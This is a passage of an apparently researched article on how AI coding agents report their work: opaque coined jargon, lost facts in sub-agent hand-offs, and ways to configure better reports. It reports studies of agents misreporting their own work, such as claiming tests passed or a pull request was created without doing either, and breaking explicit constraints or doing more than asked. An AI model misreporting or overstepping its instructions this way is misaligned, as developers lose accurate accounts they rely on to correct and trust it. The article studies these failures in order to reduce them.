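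Clark and colleagues found smaller effects in essays that models wrote from a single prompt than in chats and coding sessions. They suggest that long exchanges may encourage compression, but essays are also a different kind of writing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. When a Reddit user challenged Claude about its style, Claude replied that it was, in effect, talking to itself. This is weak evidence, because a model's explanation of its habits can be plausible without being correct.

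A better test would give the facts of a finished job to a fresh instance of the same model and compare its report with the one from the agent that did the work. The comparison would show whether the fresh instance still stacked nouns and dropped verbs. The absence of "Path 2" would prove little, because the fresh instance couldn't repeat a label it had never seen.

Training may also contribute, and there are two accounts of how. According to mcp.directory, people who rate answers during training favour long, elaborate ones, so models learn to sound expert. The article cites research on this bias and a study that linked the overuse of words like "delve" to training on human ratings, but it acknowledges that neither examined invented compounds. A preference for length also doesn't easily explain an eight-word report that leaves out most of its grammar.

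Clark and colleagues propose a different explanation. Companies now train models heavily on mathematics and code, where the reward depends on a correct answer and no reader has to understand the text. If length is also limited, this training would favour packing more into fewer words. In the Olmo family of open models, most of the rare-wording effects grew from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions, and again in the version trained to reason. That fits their explanation, though the versions also differ in other ways.

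The researchers also tested the length pressure directly by training a small open model to turn simple descriptions of events into sentences, with a penalty for every word (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026, *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*). The model learned to take the shorter of two correct wordings almost every time, for example by dropping an optional "that". Clark and colleagues add that it also preferred shorter wordings in choices it hadn't met in training. A length penalty can therefore make a model's grammar terser, but the experiment doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI used one, or that one would lead a model to invent labels.

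Differences between versions also point to training. Given the same tasks, Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the margins of error didn't overlap. Something Anthropic changed between the two models probably made the difference, but the comparisons don't show what. A post on slhck.info guesses that models correct drafts the reader never saw because training on code edits may teach them to state only what has changed, which works for code but not for prose.

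Labels could also come from sub-agents. Claude Code delivers return messages in full, so if sub-agent B calls its design "Path 2", the lead agent receives that name. If the lead agent then copied B's answer word for word to preserve its caveats, the user would see the name too. Labels can also spread through written plans. mcp.directory points out that a later session may read a plan full of undefined terms and treat it as settled fact.

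A researcher could easily test for inheritance by changing "Path 2" to "Path 7" in B's return message before the lead agent reads it, then checking whether "Path 7" appears in the final report. Clark and colleagues tested only the pressure to be brief, not the leaking of working vocabulary or the inheritance of labels. Users' accounts can't separate those two causes, because a user who sees a strange term in a report rarely knows which agent coined it.

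### The eight words, term by term

In the constructed report, about half of the terms are ones a programmer would know:

| Term | Kind | What the lead agent meant |
|---|---|---|
| Path-2 | Coined label | The design that keeps the existing login function and passes it a new value |
| shim | Technical term | A small piece of code that connects two existing parts |
| landed | Technical term, used loosely | The change is in the user's copy of the project |
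| TTL | Technical term | The length of a login session |
| drift | Coined label | A session could have one length at login and another after renewal |
| closed | Ordinary word, vague here | Login and renewal now use the same value |
| suite green | Common jargon | No test failed |

"Landed" could mislead an expert more easily than a beginner. Programmers generally use it for a change that is now in the shared version of a project, so an experienced user might conclude that colleagues already have the new code. "Closed" could also mislead, because it could mean that the agent fixed a problem or closed an entry in a list of bugs.

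Rewriting only the wording gives this, also constructed:

> I added a small piece of code that reads the session length from the settings file and passes it to the existing login code. A session now has the same length after renewal as it had at login. The tests pass.

The user can now understand every sentence, but the rewrite adds no facts. It omits that 12 tests never ran and how long a session lasts on a phone. It may even mislead more than the original, because the second sentence reads like an established result, and the skipped tests were the ones that would have checked it. But a user who remembers asking for 30-day sessions on phones can now ask whether the second sentence applies to those sessions, which "TTL drift closed" gave them no reason to do.

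Only an agent that knows what the labels mean can do this rewrite. A separate editing program that saw only the eight words would have to guess what "Path-2" means, and a wrong guess might still read well. If the lead agent copied the label from B without learning its meaning, it has to resume B and ask.

### Style instructions and word lists

The easiest remedy is a written instruction, which Claude Code users can put in an *output style* or in CLAUDE.md. An output style changes the assistant's general instructions, while Claude Code supplies CLAUDE.md afterwards as a message. For this reason, the most upvoted fix in the Reddit thread was to use an output style. The user who suggested it also noted that Claude Code's default instructions already discourage shorthand, so one more line may not be enough. Jadhav says that Claude reads the rules people put in CLAUDE.md and ignores them. Nobody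 in these accounts compared the two methods on the same tasks.

An ordinary sub-agent has its own general instructions but also receives CLAUDE.md, so a rule about the wording of its return messages is better placed there or in the lead agent's brief.

A list of banned words works poorly. When mcp.directory's writers banned "blast radius", Claude switched to "impact surface". When told to "write simply", it explained too much, including what an API is to software developers. The writers had more success with a narrower instruction to define any term that isn't obvious, in 12 words or fewer, where it first appears.

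Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 addresses "mannered prose" (metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement). Its suggested instruction contrasts "a dial worth turning" with the literal "a parameter worth varying". This instruction might have prevented the garnish and meal metaphors, but it would do little about "Path-2", which isn't a metaphor.

Readability scores can miss invented labels. The article on mcp.directory recommends aiming for 60 to 70 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which rates text by sentence length and syllables per word, with higher scores for easier text. "Path-2 shim landed, TTL drift closed, suite green" scores about 72, counting "Path-2" as one word and "TTL" as three syllables, so the scale rates it as easier to read than the article's target.

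### Controlled language

A *controlled language* restricts both grammar and vocabulary. European aircraft makers developed one, ASD-STE100, or Simplified Technical English, in the 1980s so that mechanics with limited English could follow maintenance manuals. The full standard has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words. Mehta noted in *Humanising LLM Outputs is Dumb* (August 2026) that instructions to write in Simplified Technical English were spreading among users of AI tools.

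*Pairing with AI #2* describes making an output style from a selection of the rules, and calls the result "transformational" after a few days. It reports that Opus 5 had stopped using odd analogies and self-invented jargon. This is one person's impression over a short period, but the rules address some of the forms directly. One rule, which puts the main clause first, turns "The behavior I deleted the comment about still holds" into two sentences, one about the behaviour and one about the comment.

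The author's corrected example also keeps the phrase "the spec keeps it honest", a figure of speech that the style should remove. Controlled grammar can leave a private meaning in place. It can also leave invented labels in place, because technical writing needs names for the parts of a project and a rule can't easily tell a real name from an invented one. The style has a section for the project's own vocabulary. If an agent had already written "Path 2" into the file that holds that vocabulary, the style would treat it as an approved term.

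### A reader with no context

Asking Claude to review its own draft was the most reliable fix in mcp.directory's informal testing. The user first asks which terms are undefined or hard to follow, then asks for a rewrite, so the model lists the faults before correcting them. But an agent that coined a label still has the label's meaning in its context window, so it may not flag the label as unclear to the reader.

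A fresh sub-agent doesn't have that problem. The lead agent can give it only the user's messages and the draft report, and ask it to list every term it can't explain from those two texts. The sub-agent should return questions rather than rewrites, because the lead agent has the answers. For the eight-word report, it would probably ask what Path 2 is and what had drifted. It might miss "landed" because it knows the usual meaning and can't tell that the lead agent meant something else.

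Claude Code can run a similar check automatically through a *hook*, an action it triggers at a set point. When the assistant finishes a reply, a fast model can inspect the text and send it back with a reason, up to eight times in a row. The sample hook on mcp.directory checks whether any of ten listed terms appears without a definition, so it would miss "Path-2". A hook that looked for any term the user couldn't know would also cover new labels, but it might raise more false alarms.

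### Whether shorthand saves an expert's time

Some users like the jargon, or at least find it quick to read. Commenters in the Reddit thread defended words like "footgun" as established professional vocabulary, and mcp.directory advises teams that share a shorthand and prefer speed to leave it alone. That is reasonable for "TTL", which a programmer reads faster than "the length of time for which a session remains valid". But even the most experienced engineer on the project would have to ask the agent what "Path-2" means or search the transcript, and either would take longer than the ten seconds or so needed to read the plain version.

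In *The Author Pays* (2026), the software tester who blogs as qahiccupps gives a general reply to the objection, arguing that a writer should make a text understandable once so that readers don't each have to work it out every time they read it. This applies most strongly to plans, code comments and descriptions of changes, which people reread for months. A final report may be read only once, by one person, but the program can write the plain version with about 40 extra tokens, in a job that has already used 180,000 (an invented figure), so plain wording is still worthwhile.

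A report for an expert can be short without using invented shorthand. In the Fable 5 guide, Anthropic advises leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next and writing the rest in full sentences. *Claude Code の出力を35%短くしたら、情報がむしろ増えた* (jqit_suwa, 2026) reports that Claude Code gained a built-in output style called "Concise" in August, which puts results first. In the login sessions example, an expert who doesn't care how the new code connects to the old wouldn't need the first sentence of the plain version, which is more than half of its length.

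## How much of the work the final report conveys

A report in plain words can still leave out facts that the user needs. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured this loss. One counted how many of an agent's actions its last message mentions. The other tested how many questions about the work a reader can answer from the agent's reports.

### Counting the actions a report mentions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected them from open-source developers who agreed to make their logs public. Claude Code accounted for 82.9% of the sessions.

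The study compares three records of each session. The *plan* is what the agent says it will do, the *log* is the sequence of tool calls it makes, as recorded by the surrounding program, and the *report* is its last message to the user. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the planned steps and the claims from the agent's prose. The researchers then reduced all three records to sequences of six action types: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (managing task lists and sub-agents) and other.

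Three of their measures have formulas, in which *P* is the plan, *L* the log and *R* the report, and bars give the number of items in a sequence:

*Divergence* = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

*Omission* = 1 − *m* / |*L*|

*Repair* = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. The variable *m* is the number of logged actions that match a claim in the report.

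In a small constructed example, an agent working alone plans to read the login code, change it and run the tests. It then makes eight tool calls: read, read, write, read, write, read, read, write. It never runs the tests, but it reports "I changed the login code and ran the tests."

| Constructed case | Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 1 − 2/3 | 0.33 | The agent skipped one of three planned steps |
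| Omission | 1 − 1/8 | 0.88 | The report accounts for one action in eight |
| Repair | 2/2 − 1/2 | 0.50 | The report resembles the plan more than the log |

In the 5,115 real sessions that had both a report and a log, the final message left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The share left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report is normal and is weak evidence that the work went wrong.

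To measure *recoverability*, the researchers gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the text implied, without guessing at others. They scored the list against the log with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the list is both correct and complete. In the constructed case, the list would be "write, execute". One item matches one of the eight actions, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 8), or 0.2. The average over 5,289 real sessions was 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as about a fifth of the log.

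Both results mostly reflect how much shorter reports are than logs. Each claim can match only one action, so "I read all the session code" counts as a single read even if the agent opened 12 files. A report that makes four claims about 59 actions therefore can't score below 0.93 on omission, and the median session scored 0.949. Similarly, four correct items compared with 59 actions give an F1 of only 0.13.

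The study also compares the last message with the tool calls of the whole session. The agent writes about seven messages per session in the collection, so the user may have read about many of the "omitted" actions earlier.

### Drift toward the stated plan

Agents often departed from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with an extractable plan, divergence from the plan averaged 0.357, and agents dropped 27.7% of planned steps. This did no visible harm, since developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when the agent had diverged more.

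The repair index measures whether a report resembles the agent's plan more than its log. The median was zero across 2,327 sessions, so this was not generally the case. But the index rose as the agent's work diverged from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report leans back toward the plan. If so, users would get the most misleading account of the steps when the agent had departed furthest from its plan.

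The formulas produce part of this pattern by themselves. When divergence is zero, every planned step occurs in the log in the planned order. The report then shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so repair can't be above zero. More generally, repair can't exceed divergence multiplied by |*P*| / |*R*|, so its ceiling rises with divergence. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and 95% of the effect remained, but these controls don't remove the ceiling. They could test for its influence by pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session and recalculating the correlation.

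The measure is also coarse. Repair can take only a few values when a report makes four claims, and two steps of the same type count as the same step even if they concern different files. In a check of 50 passages, about one in five of the planned steps the model extracted were not in the text. Drift toward the plan is plausible, and the constructed case shows how it could mislead a user, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

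### False claims and developers' complaints

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often reports claim something the log doesn't support. They used simple rules to match claims that named a file or command, and a language model to judge most of the rest. Together, these methods found no support for 35.3% of claims.

A human check of 99 of these claims, done without seeing the model's verdicts, found support for 36% of them. The model had found support for 67%. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model found support and the human check did not.

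The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%, though they think the true share of unsupported claims is higher. The hand check result can't replace that figure, because the researchers sampled only claims that the rules couldn't settle and balanced the sample across the model's verdicts. An unsupported claim may also be true, for example if a developer ran the tests in another window. The omission figure is less affected, since a lenient judge matches too many actions and so underestimates omission.

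In two cases, the agent reported an outcome without taking the step that would have produced it. One reported "All tests pass" after 12 actions in which every command was a text search. The other reported "Created PR #117" after only looking at existing records. *AgentSWE* found the same pattern in agents that built other agents. Four of six unsupported reports said that code worked or had passed a check, although that code had never run in its final form.

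Developers' complaints offer another way to find false reports. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and kept 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. The researchers call these episodes *misalignment* between developer and agent and sort them into seven forms:

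| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Ran commands incorrectly | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can take more than one form. In one example of misreporting, a developer asked the agent to confirm item by item that a feature was finished. The agent said all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

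In 27.6% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken a constraint, typically by saying it had met a condition when it hadn't. An example would be reporting that phone sessions still last 30 days when they don't. Overall, developers objected less often per message over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes. That growth was not statistically significant within code editors alone or command-line tools alone.

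The 22.6% is a share of complaints, not the chance that a given report is false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* points out that Tang and colleagues identify reporting errors through developers' objections. Developers can only object to false claims they notice. Tang and colleagues' count works out at about 18 misreporting episodes per 100 sessions, with some sessions containing more than one. Baumann and colleagues cite a much lower figure from the research organisation Transluce, which found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of sessions. The two counts use different definitions and partly different sessions, so the true rate remains unclear.

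Most of the complaints were about wasted effort and lost trust, and only about one episode in twelve damaged the code or another part of the system. But when the log showed that the problem was resolved, the agent had needed an explicit objection 91% of the time, and a user who accepts a false report doesn't object.

### What a reader can learn from the reports

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured content instead of counting actions. Their study, CTXGAP, uses 37 real bugs from open-source Python projects. For each bug, an agent investigated, wrote a fix, ran tests and assessed the remaining risk, reporting to the user after each stage.

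After each stage, a language model listed facts from the full record of the work, such as failures, decisions, risks and progress. It turned a sample of the more important facts into questions with reference answers. The same model then answered each question several times, seeing only the agent's reports in one condition and the full record in another. A separate grading step gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 otherwise. Because the questions and the reader are the same in both conditions, the difference in score shows what the reports failed to convey:

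*Gap* = *Acc*(*T*) − *Acc*(*U*)

*Acc* is the average score, *T* is the full record, and *U* is the user's instructions and all the reports so far. The researchers removed questions that the task description already answered and those that the reader got entirely wrong even with the full record, which left 4,799 questions.

| What the reader received | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
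| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Terminal scrollback | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without the model's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The gap between the reports and the full record is 40.7 points. *Scrollback* is everything a user could see by scrolling back through the terminal, where the assistant shortens or collapses long outputs. Scrollback closes about half the gap, but it is nearly four times as long as the reports, and the study doesn't show whether anyone would read it.

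The agents themselves scored 93.6% when the researchers asked copies of them the questions at the same point in the work. So the agents had the information when they wrote their reports, and a user who knew what to ask could have obtained it.

The difference between the first two rows of the table is also relevant to the omission figure of one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich based that figure on only the last message, and readers who saw every report scored more than twice as well as those who saw only the latest.

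The gap also appeared when the agent succeeded. In 30 of the 37 tasks, hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the bug. At the last stage of these tasks, readers scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record, a difference of 34.8 points. The gap persisted even though the agent had just been explicitly asked to assess the remaining risk.

In one task, on the web framework Django, the agent worked out that its change could cause a server error for sites with certain custom user accounts. If someone changed their password and then used another device, the site could fail instead of logging them out. The reports did not mention this condition. In another task, on the testing tool Pytest, the agent temporarily removed its fix to compare results, and the test command crashed before running anything. The agent restored the fix and repeated the comparison successfully, but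 the reports described only the successful run.

Failures were the worst-reported kind of fact. The agents scored 82 points higher than readers of their reports on questions about failures, 39 points higher on questions about progress, and 29 points higher on questions about risks. The gap for risks may be smallest partly because the agents were asked to assess them.

The full record has an advantage because the questions came from it, and they tend to be about details that only someone who did the work would know. But the gap doesn't depend entirely on exact names, since it was still 36.9 points on 74 questions that two models agreed did not require them. On a sample of answers, the gap was 40.5 points when people graded them and 41.0 when the model did. Repeating the whole measurement with a DeepSeek model, which wrote its own questions, gave a gap of 39.8 points.

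The 37 tasks were not a random sample and included relatively few hard ones. Across a larger set of 76 tasks, the gap was 43.8 points. In a separate comparison of three coding assistants on 12 tasks, the gap ranged from 39 to 49 points and was 40.7 for Claude Code.

### Whether a summary should leave these facts out

A summary is supposed to omit things, and nobody wants a list of 59 tool calls. This is a good objection to the omission figure, which gives the twelfth file search the same weight as the deletion of a database. The objection also applies to some of the facts in CTXGAP. In the Pytest case, the agent undid the failed step and got the intended result, so the user probably lost nothing by not hearing about it. The Django risk is different, because the owner of an affected site would want to know about it before installing the change.

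Xu and colleagues tried to separate these cases. Two language models judged 200 of the questions without seeing how well readers had answered them. They marked a fact as relevant if it would help a supervisor choose the next step, judge progress or assess risk. On the 125 scored questions about facts that both models marked as relevant, readers got 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record. This 36.1-point gap was only slightly smaller than the overall one.

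This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. The two models marked 78% and 73% of the questions as relevant, which suggests they applied a loose standard, and no human checked their judgements. In the sample, the gap was larger for irrelevant facts, as expected if agents choose sensibly what to report. But when the researchers reweighted the sample to match the full set of questions, that difference reversed under one model's labels.

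The researchers also tested whether missing facts would change what a supervisor does next. A model playing the supervisor wrote an instruction from the reports alone, then wrote another after receiving one extra fact. The instruction changed 72% of the time when the fact was missing from the reports and 53% of the time when the reports already supported it, a paired difference of 18.9 points. But only one of the seven instructions they inspected was explicitly about the new fact, so the result is weak evidence that supervisors would make better decisions if given the missing facts.

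A stronger test would give real developers either the ordinary reports or reports with the missing facts restored, and compare the mistakes each group catches. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to conclude that reports leave out some facts users need, but not that every missing fact is a fault.

### Facts mentioned without enough detail

Two people examined 195 of the facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. By their estimates, facts that the reports mentioned but insufficiently supported accounted for 55% and 59% of the gap, and facts that the reports never mentioned accounted for 42% and 34%. In very few cases did the report contain everything the reader needed. Insufficiently supported facts were the largest category in both estimates, but the margins of error are too wide to call them a majority.

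In one case, a report said that the agent had tested with a fake version of a database program, but not that it had written two test scripts or what each one did. A user may not need those details. But in the constructed login-session job, "12 skipped" also leaves out detail, and the user can't tell from it that the skipped tests covered phones. Similarly, the coined label "TTL drift closed" mentions a change that the user can't identify. The omission measure would count all three statements as successes, because each refers to something the agent did.

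Xu and colleagues tried several ways of improving the reports:

| Change | Effect on the reader's score |
|---|---|
| Add a mention of the missing fact | No detectable gain (−0.2 points) |
| Add evidence from the record instead of a mention | +18.9 points |
| Rewrite the reports at about the same total length | +8.3 points |
| The same, aimed at the kinds of fact that reports usually lack | +8.5 points |
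| Append an ordinary summary of progress | +0.8 points |
| Append a summary with fixed headings | +7.7 points |

The rows come from different sets of questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The first two used 99 facts that the human annotators had marked as mentioned but insufficient. Each piece of added evidence was a passage of up to about 220 tokens from the record. The researchers knew the reference answer when they chose the passage, and some passages contained that answer almost word for word. Without the 11 closest matches, the gain was 13.8 points. An agent writing a report doesn't know what its reader will ask, so it is unlikely to do as well.

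The rewrites are closer to what an agent could do. They raised the score from 67.2% to about 75.5% without making the reports longer, so length alone doesn't explain what is missing. But the model that rewrote the reports had the full record and could look back over the work, so the result doesn't show that an agent would write reports this good if asked. Telling the model which kinds of fact to focus on made no detectable difference in this experiment.

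Such guidance helped more when the writer had extra room. Another test covered only missing facts that readers couldn't infer from the reports. Readers recovered 3% of these facts from an ordinary progress summary, 28% from a summary with fixed headings, and 60% from a long one that covered failures, facts, progress and the state of the system. The long summary had a median length of about 5,700 characters, compared with 1,600 for the ordinary one. A user who asks only for "a summary of progress" will therefore learn little that the earlier reports didn't already convey.

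### Delegated work

None of these figures isolates work done by sub-agents, although such work is common. In the September 2026 release of their collection, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code started at least one sub-agent in 48% of its sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich put calls to sub-agents in the same "orchestrate" category as task-list updates and give no omission figure for any single category. Tang and colleagues merged the output of sub-agents into the lead agent's messages before looking for misalignment. CTXGAP compares an agent's reports with its full record but doesn't separate delegated tasks from the rest.

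The omission measure could even make a delegated job look better reported. Suppose that in the constructed login-session job the lead agent makes five tool calls to start sub-agents A, B and C, open one file and rerun one test command. The three sub-agents make 60 calls between them. The final report contains three claims, one about each sub-agent's work.

| Constructed example | Actions in the log | Actions matched | Omission |
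|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent's calls only | 5 | 3 | 0.40 |
| All agents' calls | 65 | 3 | 0.95 |

A study that counts only the lead agent's calls would rate the report far above average for how much of the work it conveys, while one that also counts the sub-agents' calls would rate the same report slightly below average. Leaving the sub-agents' calls out of the log can also make a true claim look unsupported, such as "All tests pass" when a sub-agent ran the tests.

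*Lost in Delegation* comes closest to measuring the whole chain, but its tasks are factual questions that require a web search. It compares an agent that does its own searching with a lead agent that receives only its sub-agents' final answers. On facts older than the models' training data, both got 77% right when the lead agent had to delegate every question. On newer facts, the single agent got 75% right and the lead agent 66%.

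Some of the traces show how information was lost between agents. In one, a sub-agent couldn't open a page on the World Bank's site and didn't report this, so the lead agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. In another, a sub-agent returned 2016 as the publication year of a novel, and the lead agent rejected it because its own memory gave 2022. The study scores only whether the final answer is correct, so it doesn't test whether a user could tell from that answer that a search had failed.

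*AppSci-Bench* measured the step from the lead agent to the sub-agent, where hand-off loss affected 9.9% of builds. No study appears to have followed the same facts from a sub-agent's work to the user. The existing percentages can't be multiplied to estimate the total loss, because a return message and a final report have different readers, and the lead agent can recover a missing fact by questioning the sub-agent or opening a file.

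Researchers could adapt CTXGAP's method to measure this loss directly. They would draw questions from a sub-agent's transcript, then have the same reader answer them from the transcript, the return message and the final report in turn. In the constructed example, one question would be which tests did not run, and only C's transcript contains the answer. The drop in score at each step would show whether the sub-agent or the lead agent had lost the detail. Some of the data already exist in Baumann and colleagues' collection, which includes sub-agents' transcripts for the assistants that record them.

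## Writing a report the user can act on

The CTXGAP experiments showed that an agent usually still has the facts its report leaves out. Anyone who configures a coding assistant or gives it a job can therefore get some of those facts included by asking for them in advance.

### What to include

Seven things belong in the report, and each guards against a particular mistake:

| Include | Mistake this prevents |
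|---|---|
| The outcome | The user takes a finished edit for a finished job |
| Departures from the request | The user thinks they got exactly what they asked for |
| What failed and what the agents skipped | The user reads silence as success |
| Assumptions | An agent's guess becomes policy although nobody chose it |
| Claims nobody has verified | The user releases code because of an untested claim |
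| Decisions for the user | The agent's choice stands because the user never noticed the question |
| Where the evidence is | The user has to trust a claim or redo the work to check it |

A report should open with the outcome. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* suggests telling the model that its first sentence should answer "what happened" or "what did you find". The report should also cover the whole job. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1 can finish a long task with a message about only the last step. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends telling the model to treat its final answer as the user's first look at the work, because the interface collapses earlier updates when that answer appears.

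An agent can depart from the request by doing too much as well as too little. Anthropic suggests instructing Fable 5.1 to complete the rest of a job if one part is blocked, and to explain exactly what it left out and why. If it notices an unrelated bug, it should list the bug as a follow-up and leave the code alone.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* requires the agent to mark every item in its plan as Done, Blocked or Cancelled before finishing, with a reason for the last two. This would expose planned steps that agents drop without comment, but it can miss work skipped within a broad item. In the constructed login-session job, "run the tests" counts as Done even though 12 tests never ran, so the agent also has to report what it skipped within finished items.

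Assumptions and unverified claims are easy to confuse, but different people have to settle them. Only the user can confirm the agent's assumption that the web session length should stay at 30 days by default, while a test can settle its unverified claim that a phone session still lasts 30 days after renewal.

When the user has to decide something, the agent should first do all the work that doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advises asking for approval only once there is a concrete result to review. The GPT-5.3-Codex instructions call for numbered options so the user can reply with a single digit.

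The same instructions call for a file path and, where useful, a line number for each reference to code. *System Prompt of Codex*, a published copy of earlier Codex instructions, specifies files as evidence for code changes and terminal output as evidence for test results. This division is sensible because code shows what the program is meant to do, which may differ from what the test output shows it did.

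A team can put these requirements in its standing instructions. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends using AGENTS.md, which Codex loads automatically, to record what "done" means and how to verify the work. The instructions should ask for a short explanation of each important choice instead of the agent's full reasoning. Anthropic warns that asking Fable 5 to reproduce its reasoning can trigger a refusal, after which an application may fall back to an older model.

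On a long job, the lead agent may also compact its conversation before it writes the report, and it can't report details it loses in the process. Anthropic suggests instructing the agent to preserve problems and how it handled them, rejected options, the user's constraints, the current state, open questions, and exact names and numbers. The agent should also keep the user's words more closely than its own.

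### Auditing claims before reporting them

An agent's report can include everything it should cover and still contain false statements. For long runs with Fable 5, Anthropic recommends an instruction to "audit each claim against a tool result from this session" before reporting progress. The agent keeps the claims that a result supports and marks the rest as unverified. If tests failed, it includes the output. It states verified results without hedging, so that the user can tell from the remaining hedges which claims to check.

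Anthropic says that in its testing this instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports even on tasks designed to elicit them". Its guide doesn't specify how many tasks were tested, how often agents fabricated reports without the instruction, what counted as a fabricated report, or whether the agents delegated any work. Because some tasks were designed to provoke fabrication, the result may not show how much the instruction helps on ordinary jobs. The result also concerns only invented claims, and a report without any can still omit the 12 skipped tests.

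The audit is weaker when the lead agent has delegated the work, because the only tool result the lead agent can check may be a sub-agent's return message. Suppose sub-agent B writes "I checked the renewal code" without opening it. The lead agent drafts the same claim, finds B's message supporting it, and keeps the claim. The lead agent has then confirmed only that it repeated B accurately, not that the code was checked.

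In some set-ups, the lead agent has even less evidence to check. Anthropic recommends letting Fable 5.1 continue working while its sub-agents run. The tool that starts a sub-agent returns immediately, and the sub-agent's answer arrives later as a user message, so the tool result shows only that B started. A lead agent that followed the audit instruction literally would have to mark everything B did as unverified.

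The lead agent can avoid both problems by checking the evidence behind the return message:

| Constructed claim | Evidence in the lead agent's window | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Web sessions use the new setting" | B's message | Open the lines B changed |
| "All tests pass" | C's message | Rerun the test command and print only the counts |
| "Phone sessions last 30 days after renewal" | B's message, with no test behind it | Report the claim as unverified |

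Rerunning the tests would reveal the 12 skipped ones even if C had not mentioned them. A team could add this instruction, also constructed, to Anthropic's:

If a claim rests on a sub-agent's message, the assistant should open the file or rerun the command behind it, using the current version of the code. If it can't, it should write that a sub-agent reported the claim and that the claim is unchecked.

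The sub-agents need the audit instruction too, so the team should put it in CLAUDE.md or the brief.

Extra checking isn't always worthwhile. Anthropic advises developers to remove verification instructions for Opus 5, which already checks its work, and not to have it double-check with sub-agents. For Fable 5, Anthropic recommends verifying long jobs with fresh sub-agents. Opening B's changed lines doesn't count as double-checking, because the lead agent has never seen them. The same instruction may not suit every model, so a developer can test it by changing "12 skipped" to "0 skipped" in C's return message and seeing whether the false number appears in the final report.

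### Messages the user sees word for word

In some applications, the user sees only summaries of what the agent writes during a long job. Anthropic suggests a tool called `send_to_user` for anything the user must read exactly as written. When the agent calls the tool, the application displays the contents of its only field, `message`, unchanged and returns a simple acknowledgement, and the agent continues working. Anthropic recommends the tool for finished pieces of work, progress updates with specific numbers, and direct answers to questions the user asks during the job.

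Fable 5 rarely calls the tool unless its general instructions explain when to use it. Those instructions must also rule out using it for routine narration, or the important messages will be lost.

The tool displays exactly what the lead agent wrote, which may already be a poor summary of a sub-agent's message. If the lead agent has shortened C's test results to "tests pass", the user sees only those two words. To show C's own words, the developer would have to make the application copy them directly to the screen. That would work well for a single field, such as the list of skipped tests, but users would soon tire of reading every return message in full.

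The tool is also useful because it delivers the message early. If C can't run the database tests, the lead agent can tell the user at once, and the user can start the database while the lead agent reads B's edit. Similarly, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 can use an asynchronous question tool to ask the user something and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI also says that in Codex, GPT-6 Astra proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate if the user doesn't reply. The final report then has to include those assumptions, because the user may never have seen the question.

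### Progress updates and early endings

The right instruction for progress updates depends on how much the model writes without one. Opus 5 narrates its work without being asked, so Anthropic suggests one sentence before the first tool call and then an update only when the agent finds something important or changes direction. Fable 5.1 can go quiet for minutes at a time. Anthropic advises developers to check first that their application displays the model's updates, since the default setting returns them empty. It then advises removing old instructions such as "hold all findings for the final response" and asking for a closing recap of what the agent found, what it did and what comes next.

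More recent models may need less correction. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* says that the model's updates and summaries state plainly what it did, what it found and what it needs from the user, though this is the company's description of its own product. Anthropic's November guide to Fable 5.2 still lists long turns that look silent among the problems developers may notice. It also says that the effort setting barely changes the length of the model's replies, so a developer who wants a shorter or longer report has to ask for one.

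Fable 5.2 also sometimes stops before the job is done, more often at low and medium effort. Its last message may then list what remains or offer to continue. Such a list can look like careful disclosure, and an instruction to report unfinished work might encourage it. OpenAI's suggested instruction for GPT-6.2 counters this by telling the model to complete any remaining steps and verification before it finishes. In the login-session job, nobody has searched the admin tools for code that sets the session length. The lead agent can check this with one search, so it should do that instead of listing the gap. It should leave an item open only if it can't settle it itself.

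### What to leave out

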